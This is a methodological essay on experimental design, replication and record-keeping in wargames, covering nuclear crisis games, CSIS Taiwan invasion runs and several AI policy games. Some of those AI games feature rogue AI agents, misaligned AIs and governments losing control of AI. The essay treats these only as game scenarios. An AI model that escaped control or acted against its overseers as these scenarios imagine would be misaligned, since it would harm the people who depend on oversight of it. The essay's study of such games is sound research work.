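The researchers controlled the comparison by leaving out most of what happens in a crisis. There was no opposing team or adjudicator, and a team's first plan had no effect on its second crisis. The results are therefore evidence about opening moves, but not about how a crisis would end. Players also weakened some of the experimental control, because just over 30% of the teams without an exploit in the severe crisis wrote one into their plans anyway.

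Schneider and colleagues interpret the exploit's popularity as a sign of overconfidence. But the briefing gave the exploit a high probability of success, so teams that relied on it may have believed the briefing. The teams that invented an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence, since nobody had told them it would work.

### SIGNAL and the survey that disagreed with it

SIGNAL has more runs than any other human wargame described here. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it to test whether countries with "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as small, precise ones, are more likely to use nuclear weapons. Three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete online for resources and territory over five rounds. The nuclear-armed players had only large weapons in 209 games and had tailored ones as well in 216. Fixed rules decide what each move does, so the game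 needs no adjudicator.

The tailored weapons made almost no difference. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both versions. But even with 425 games, the margin of error is more than eight percentage points either way, so the tailored weapons could still have modestly raised or lowered that rate.

Reddie and Goldblum also presented similar crises to 208 people in a survey. Their regression implies that about 33% of those with only large weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with about 64% of those who also had tailored weapons. The effect of having tailored weapons differed between the survey and the game by more than chance would explain.

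The survey may exaggerate the effect. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. When the researchers counted only each person's top recommendation, the rates were about 9% and 15%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Survey respondents also face no consequences for recommending a weapon, but a SIGNAL player has to spend resources on it and may face retaliation. This makes the game's result more believable, although nobody can check either method against a real nuclear crisis.

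Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the two methods together give limited support to the idea that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely, though the game alone gives very little. Reinhardt and colleagues, who worked on the same project, report that it found no statistically significant difference. They suggest that having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than which kind.

SIGNAL also shows the danger of counting players instead of games. The estimated effect of tailored weapons on nuclear use is the same whether the analysis uses 425 games or the 850 nuclear-armed players in them, but the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.218 to 0.154. Entering every game twice would produce the same drop, which makes the result look more precise without adding any evidence. The effect here is too small for this to matter, but a borderline result could become "significant"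 this way.

Random assignment can also fail after play begins. Reddie and Goldblum excluded games that a player had abandoned. If players who had just lost their cities to a nuclear strike were more likely to quit in one version of the game than in the other, comparing the remaining games would no longer be fair.

SIGNAL gave up a good deal of realism. Its countries are called Green, Purple and Orange, and its players came from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for small paid tasks and other convenient sources. Nuclear use was far more common than in the International Crisis Wargame, where only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons even in the severe crisis. Both games are well controlled, so this difference shows that experimental control does little to make a game's overall rate of nuclear use a guide to the real rate.

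### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

CSIS varied its assumptions between runs but did not assign them at random. Three runs used the assumptions that Cancian and colleagues considered most likely. Two used assumptions that favoured the United States and its partners, and most of the rest used ones that favoured China.

China failed to conquer Taiwan in all three base runs. Two ended in a decisive Chinese defeat and one in a stalemate that was going badly for China. On their own, three failures in three runs are consistent with a true failure rate as low as 37%, but the runs with moderately pessimistic assumptions add support, since none of them ended in a clear Chinese victory.

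Play varied widely under similar assumptions. US aircraft losses in the pessimistic runs ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan, where Chinese missiles destroyed them on the ground. An average from three or four such runs would be almost meaningless.

Adjudication was stricter than in most games. When 25 supersonic missiles approach a group of ships, for example, the players roll a 20-sided die and read the number of hits from a table. But repeating the game cannot correct an error in the table. About 7% of supersonic missiles hit their targets in the base runs, compared with 27% of missiles in real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves. The team therefore tried a rate of 25%, but it changed several other assumptions in those runs too.

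The design's main weakness is that it changes several assumptions at once. All the pessimistic runs assumed that a widely held American missile could not hit moving ships. Most of them also changed at least three other things, such as how soon the United States joined the war or how well Taiwan's army fought. The effects of these changes cannot be separated from the results alone, and the team does not claim otherwise. Testing every combination of 25 assumptions with two possible values each would take about 33.5 million scenarios.

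The runs were not fully independent either. Some people took part repeatedly, which let them avoid strategies that had already failed but also gave them shared habits. The report's summary says the rules stayed the same throughout, but a later chapter says they changed slightly in response to players' advice.

The main reason to trust the conclusion about missiles is the explanation for it, rather than the number of runs. China has to bring its army across the sea, and without enough long-range anti-ship missiles the United States cannot sink the transports quickly from a safe distance. The runs helped identify that problem, and naval experts can judge the explanation without another game.

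### How the AI games compare

RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency used one scenario, so they have no comparison group. *Intelligence Rising* has far more games, but its organisers did not assign groups to versions at random. The versions suited different audiences, so a difference in results might come from the players rather than the rules.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargaming on AI and nuclear risk. It praises a recent tabletop exercise about AI in nuclear command systems but notes that it was not specifically an experiment.

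In the AI Futures Project's game, dice can set the AI's goals, which randomises one premise. If the group has recorded each roll and ending, it already has the data for a small experiment. Thirty games, split evenly between aligned and misaligned AIs, would probably distinguish a 70% rate of disaster from a 10% rate. Distinguishing 50% from 30% would take about 190 games. The facilitator would also have to make rulings without knowing the AI's goals, which is difficult when the AI's player keeps asking for secret actions.

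RAND could run a cleaner experiment by changing one page of Robot Insurgency so that the rogue agents send a list of demands in half the runs and stay silent in the other half. If 80% of groups asked China for help when the agents were silent and 40% did when they made demands, about 46 runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for one scenario, but RAND has run the whole "Day After AGI" series hundreds of times.

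### What control costs

League and Dawson complain that most of the games they have reviewed that are described as analytic lack adequate controls and do not properly measure statistical significance. They accept that human games are expensive and that players' moods and backgrounds are hard to control. The criticism is fair when organisers claim to have found a cause, but it matters much less when they aim to find a problem that nobody had considered.

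A tightly controlled game can also prevent players from doing what would have been most informative. In the International Crisis Wargame, a team could choose diplomacy from the list but could not strike a deal, because nobody was playing the other country. In an AI game, the most interesting result might be an inspection agreement that no designer had thought of. Replacing negotiation with a menu of 16 actions would let the designers count players' choices, but it would also prevent players from reaching such an agreement.

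The SIGNAL project dealt with this trade-off by building several versions. In the tabletop version, senior experts talk freely and a control team decides what happens. The board game has fixed rules but lets players bargain face to face. The online game restricts how players interact and records far more data, and the survey has no interaction. Reinhardt and colleagues recommend moving between open and controlled games, using open games to generate ideas and controlled ones to test them.

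An AI project could do the same. If several open games ended with governments fighting over who controlled a company's data centres, the designers could write a one-hour game about that dispute alone and vary whether the company had asked for government protection. The short game would leave out much of the original crisis, but organisers could run it 50 times.

### Thousands of runs with one model

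A researcher can cheaply run a language model 10,000 times overnight, but all those runs share the same training, much as games can share a facilitator. If runs of one model have a correlation of 0.2, then 1,000 of them, or even a million, provide only about as much evidence as five independent runs about how different groups or models would behave. The correlation could be much higher in cases like the AI race game, where Claude Opus 5's play fell into only two of the eleven patterns that people produced.

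Large numbers of runs also make trivial differences look important. Suppose a model escalates in 50% of 10,000 games with one briefing and 52% of 10,000 with another. That difference is statistically significant, but it could come from a single word in the briefing and disappear in the next version of the model. Researchers should test several wordings of each briefing on several models from different developers, and report each model's results separately. Even then, results from models trained on much the same text are not independent of each other.

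Thousands of runs are useful when the question is about the model itself. A defence ministry that plans to use one model as an adviser needs to know how that model behaves, including mistakes it makes only once in 500 crises. Games with human players cannot show this, and a few dozen runs of the model would probably miss such rare mistakes.

### Replication by other teams

Repeating a game reduces the influence of luck, but if the same people run it every time, their biases remain. In a replication, a separate team runs the game with its own facilitators and players. Goldblum and Reddie consider this essential for an experimental game. The data from SIGNAL and the International Crisis Wargame have been published, so others can check the calculations. That is much easier than replicating the game, but it cannot show whether new groups would behave the same way.

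A second series of games on a related subject is not a replication either. For *Lights Out?*, CSIS ran 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. These extend the earlier work on invasion but cannot confirm its results, because a blockade poses different problems.

Results from small replications can differ widely by chance. Suppose governments lose control of AI in nine of one team's ten games and in five of another team's ten. If the true rate were the same for both teams, a gap that large would appear about one time in seven, so it could easily be mistaken for a failure to replicate. The teams should agree before play on how many runs they need and what size of difference would count as a disagreement.

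AI organisations could share this work. If ten institutes each ran the same short game four times with their own facilitator, and the correlation were again 0.2, the 40 games would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones. Under the same assumption, the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games are equivalent to half that number. The institutes would still share the rulebook and any mistakes in it, so at least a few of them should write their own rulebooks.

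## Recording play and reporting lessons

Another team can check or repeat a game only if the first team wrote down what happened. Readers also depend on that record, since few of them saw the game.

In a hypothetical AI game, the player for Washington offers to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Her team is split, and she makes the offer mainly because the turn is about to end. The facilitator gives hardliners in Beijing a one in three chance of blocking the deal. He rolls a die, the deal survives, and the game ends well.

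The notetaker, trying to follow three conversations, writes "US offers inspections, China accepts", which leaves out the split, the clock and the die. In the debrief, the players say the deal was obviously the turning point. This may be hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. A year later, the facilitator remembers "the game where inspections saved the world" better than the four duller games, and he recommends inspections in his paper on all five.

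Nobody in this story lied. Each person passed on a slightly tidier version, and a lucky roll ended up as a lesson about diplomacy.

### Three facilitators and 43 games

The findings from *Intelligence Rising* come from a structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting judgements in a fixed order so that people influence each other less. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states or companies. Facilitators filled in the form for 17 of the 43 games and wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of all games. At least 15 or so games therefore had neither document.

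Alexander Saeri, the author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator his own forms to reread. Each facilitator separately listed his answers to three questions. The three then met, sorted their answers into clusters on virtual sticky notes, named the clusters and added further observations as they talked.

The first question was which insights about AI's impact over the next ten years policymakers need to hear. A facilitator could answer that without thinking about the games, and some of the published answers rely heavily on other evidence. For example, the argument that a few companies hold most of the power over AI draws on the market for AI chips and on where top researchers choose to work. It may well be right, but the games add little evidence for it. Answers to the second question, about recurring storylines and player behaviour, are much closer to a record of play. The third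 question was how the facilitators' own views had changed.

If all three facilitators independently listed the same pattern, it probably did recur. The procedure can also establish that something happened at least once, but it gives much weaker support for a rate, such as "in almost every game". The facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 games, including some they ran together. At least 32 games had only one of them present, so neither of the others could correct his memory. The facilitators also found it harder to keep track of the whole story in online games, because players were using several video calls and private messages at once.

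The forms could even make facilitators' memories less accurate if facilitators preferred to write up dramatic games. Suppose 14 of the 43 games ended in catastrophe, and facilitators completed forms for 10 of those but only 7 of the other 29. Catastrophe would then appear in 59% of the forms, compared with 33% of the games. A facilitator who reread his forms before the elicitation would overestimate how often games ended in catastrophe.

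### RAND's after-action reports

RAND's analysts work from written notes, so they rely less on memory. In their report on Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues often state how many of the four groups raised an issue. All four discussed who had launched the attack, two discussed how the public would react, and one pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications the government needed. So readers can see that the call for secure communications comes from one group, although it appears in the same list as capabilities that all four wanted.

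The report uses phrases like "many participants", which makes it harder to tell who held each view. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. One group was all officials, while another had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. Smith and colleagues do not say which group raised secure communications, so the idea could have come from people who have managed emergencies or from people who have only studied them.

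The report usually separates what participants said from what the analysts conclude, often introducing the conclusions with "this implies". Participants in all four runs questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and asked whether it could target the riskiest ones. The analysts infer that the government needs to know which machines are in use and work with the companies that own them. Their suggestion that the machines may need built-in shutdown switches is a proposal rather than an observation. To their credit, Smith and colleagues also report that two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

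Some interpretation begins earlier, during note-taking. The notetakers listened for issues, capabilities and response plans that participants said would be useful, and for others that the discussion only implied. That almost guarantees a list of things the government lacks. If a group thought existing arrangements were good enough, notes taken this way might barely show it.

The report also says that the need to trace the attack "emerged" from play. But the designers withheld the attacker's identity and invited participants to consider who was responsible, so the subject was likely to come up. By contrast, two groups chose to discuss the public's reaction. Notetakers could mark each topic as prompted or unprompted with almost no extra effort.

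Smith and colleagues disclose in a footnote that the organisers made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between runs, to sharpen the discussion, but don't specify them. Organisers of "Day After" exercises have long done this. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, they ran an exercise about a conflict with Iran six times in evolving versions. Revising an exercise is sensible when the aim is to improve it, but a phrase like "in all exercises" then combines groups that faced slightly different situations. Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view and their list of capabilities incomplete, but they have no section on the limits of the method.

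In Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and then an American company announces that it has already built it and asks for government support. In their summary, Predd and colleagues connect participants' recommendations to their beliefs. Participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. This is a good way to report a disagreement because it shows readers which belief each policy depends on.

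The summary treats the beliefs as the reason for the recommendations, but the influence could run the other way. Someone who already wants to race may play down the dangers to defend that position. Asking participants to write down their beliefs before discussing any policies would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

Wording can also make an opinion look like a result. In the summary of the FlowGPT exercises by Shamir and colleagues, specific advice to the organisations most exposed to attack "was found more useful" than broad warnings or silence. But the participants all played cabinet members, so none of them received the advice. It would be more accurate to write that participants thought specific advice would be more useful.

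### Accounts by players

Players' own posts are often the most vivid accounts of AI games, but each covers only what one player saw. Adler knew which values the dice had given his AI, while another player might have misjudged that AI throughout the game. Neither could hear every private conversation. People are also more likely to write about a game that impressed or annoyed them.

Some events follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. A reader who learns that "one participant" expected the government to seize an AI company then can't tell whether that person was a former cabinet secretary or a student. Organisers could make these accounts more useful by asking every player to write a page about what happened before they discuss it in the debrief, so that they don't influence each other's memories. The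 organisers could then check the parts of the story on which players disagree.

### What a better record needs

Organisers should write a data collection plan before play, setting out what they want to learn, who will record it and how they will define it. For instance, they could define "coordination" as an agreement that lasts at least one full turn and requires at least two rival teams to give something up. One model is RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations*, a published guide to a tabletop exercise that compares ways of organising a military command. It covers the materials, a preparation session and the measures that 12 to 24 participants will evaluate, so other teams can follow the same steps or criticise them.

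During play, someone should log every important move, the odds the facilitator gave it, the dice roll, the ruling and the reason for it. Part of this log may already exist in some games. *Intelligence Rising* uses Google Slides and the chat platform Discord, so the organisers could save the written moves and messages if players agreed, but they would still need a notetaker for spoken bargaining.

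Two people should then code the record independently, which means sorting what happened into the categories in the plan. Suppose they each read the logs of 40 games and decide whether rivals coordinated. Both find coordination in 32 games, and they agree about 34 of the 40, or 85%. That sounds reassuring, but two coders who each answered "yes" 80% of the time at random would agree in 68% of games (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A measure called kappa corrects for this:

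kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

The coders achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so their definition probably needs work. They also shouldn't know how the games ended, because they may interpret a vague promise as coordination if the game ended well and as a broken promise if it ended badly.

Organisers also need to disclose every run, including those they don't write up. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, the AI-generated virus and the economic scenarios cover only 46 of the hundreds of simulations that RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run. Some of the other sessions may have been purely for training, and Girven promised further reports in 2025, but readers can't tell whether the published runs are typical. A public list would help, with one line per run giving the date, the version of the scenario, the kinds of player and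 whether the results have appeared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues come closer to this by giving some details of the individual games in an appendix and explaining that they left out games with a set of policy rules introduced in 2023.

A public record also lets outsiders catch ordinary mistakes. Shamir and colleagues write in their summary that six issues dominated discussion, but they list seven. Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide 38 games into 22 paid and 17 free, which adds up to 39. Neither error affects a conclusion, but a similar error in a count of AI takeovers could.

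The records then need to be archived where other researchers can use them. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative Collection* is a public archive of wargames that includes designs and data, so that other people can evaluate and repeat the games. Its holdings range from a Prussian guide of 1824 to the SIGMA games on Vietnam. It has listed 374 items, but its subject index showed only one under AI and autonomy. The index may be incomplete, since its largest category had just 28 items. An archive like this would be a good place to keep records of AI games, and researchers could use it to compare games by organisers who have never worked together.

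### What confidentiality buys

Officials may speak openly only if nobody will quote them. An official in the FlowGPT exercises might not have admitted that agencies had no assessment of exposed infrastructure if she had expected a newspaper to quote her by name. An audio recorder on the table could also make officials less open, even if the organisers promised never to release the recording. A transcript that named the weakest systems could also help an attacker.

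Removing names doesn't always hide who said what. In the first Robot Insurgency exercise, only one of the 14 players was a current or former principal (a top-level official), so anyone who had been in the room could identify the source of a remark attributed to "a former principal".

Organisers can keep people's remarks confidential and still publish what the teams did. For example, a report could say that the US team ordered a shutdown and that the facilitator gave it a 40% chance of working. That shouldn't embarrass anyone, and it is more useful to readers than knowing who argued for the shutdown. If the rest of the notes are too sensitive to publish, an independent researcher could read the full set under the same confidentiality rules and publish a short statement on whether the report matches them. Sealing the record for decades would also protect people, but the record would be released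 too late to correct advice about AI.

Students have less to keep confidential, and many *Intelligence Rising* players might have agreed to an anonymous transcript. In a small exercise for officials, frank admissions may be the most valuable thing the organisers learn, so confidentiality matters more.

### Rewriting a finding

One of the published lessons from *Intelligence Rising* is that "outcomes leading to positive futures almost always require coordination". With the basic facts about the games included, it might read:

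Three facilitators, who had helped to design the game, ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Players took the roles of rival states and companies racing to build advanced AI. AI progressed faster in the game than the designers expected it to in reality, and the facilitators decided how safe the resulting AI was. They judged that games which ended well had almost always involved coordination between rivals. For this they relied on their recollections, forms for 17 games and some reports to clients, rather than a count.

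The new version is much longer and less quotable. It also replaces "require" with "involved", because the facilitators saw coordination come before good endings but couldn't tell whether good endings were possible without it.

Even "almost always" could mislead without a count of how often rivals also coordinated in the games that ended badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 43 games ended well, and that rivals coordinated in 9 of those 10 and in 30 of the 33 that ended badly. Then 23% of the games with coordination ended well, compared with 25% of those without it, so coordination made no visible difference even though it occurred in almost every game that ended well.

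The organisers could start counting with the 17 forms they already have, which cover both agreements and endings. Two people who had never run the game could code the forms in a few days, though they would have to consider that facilitators may have chosen to write up the most dramatic games.
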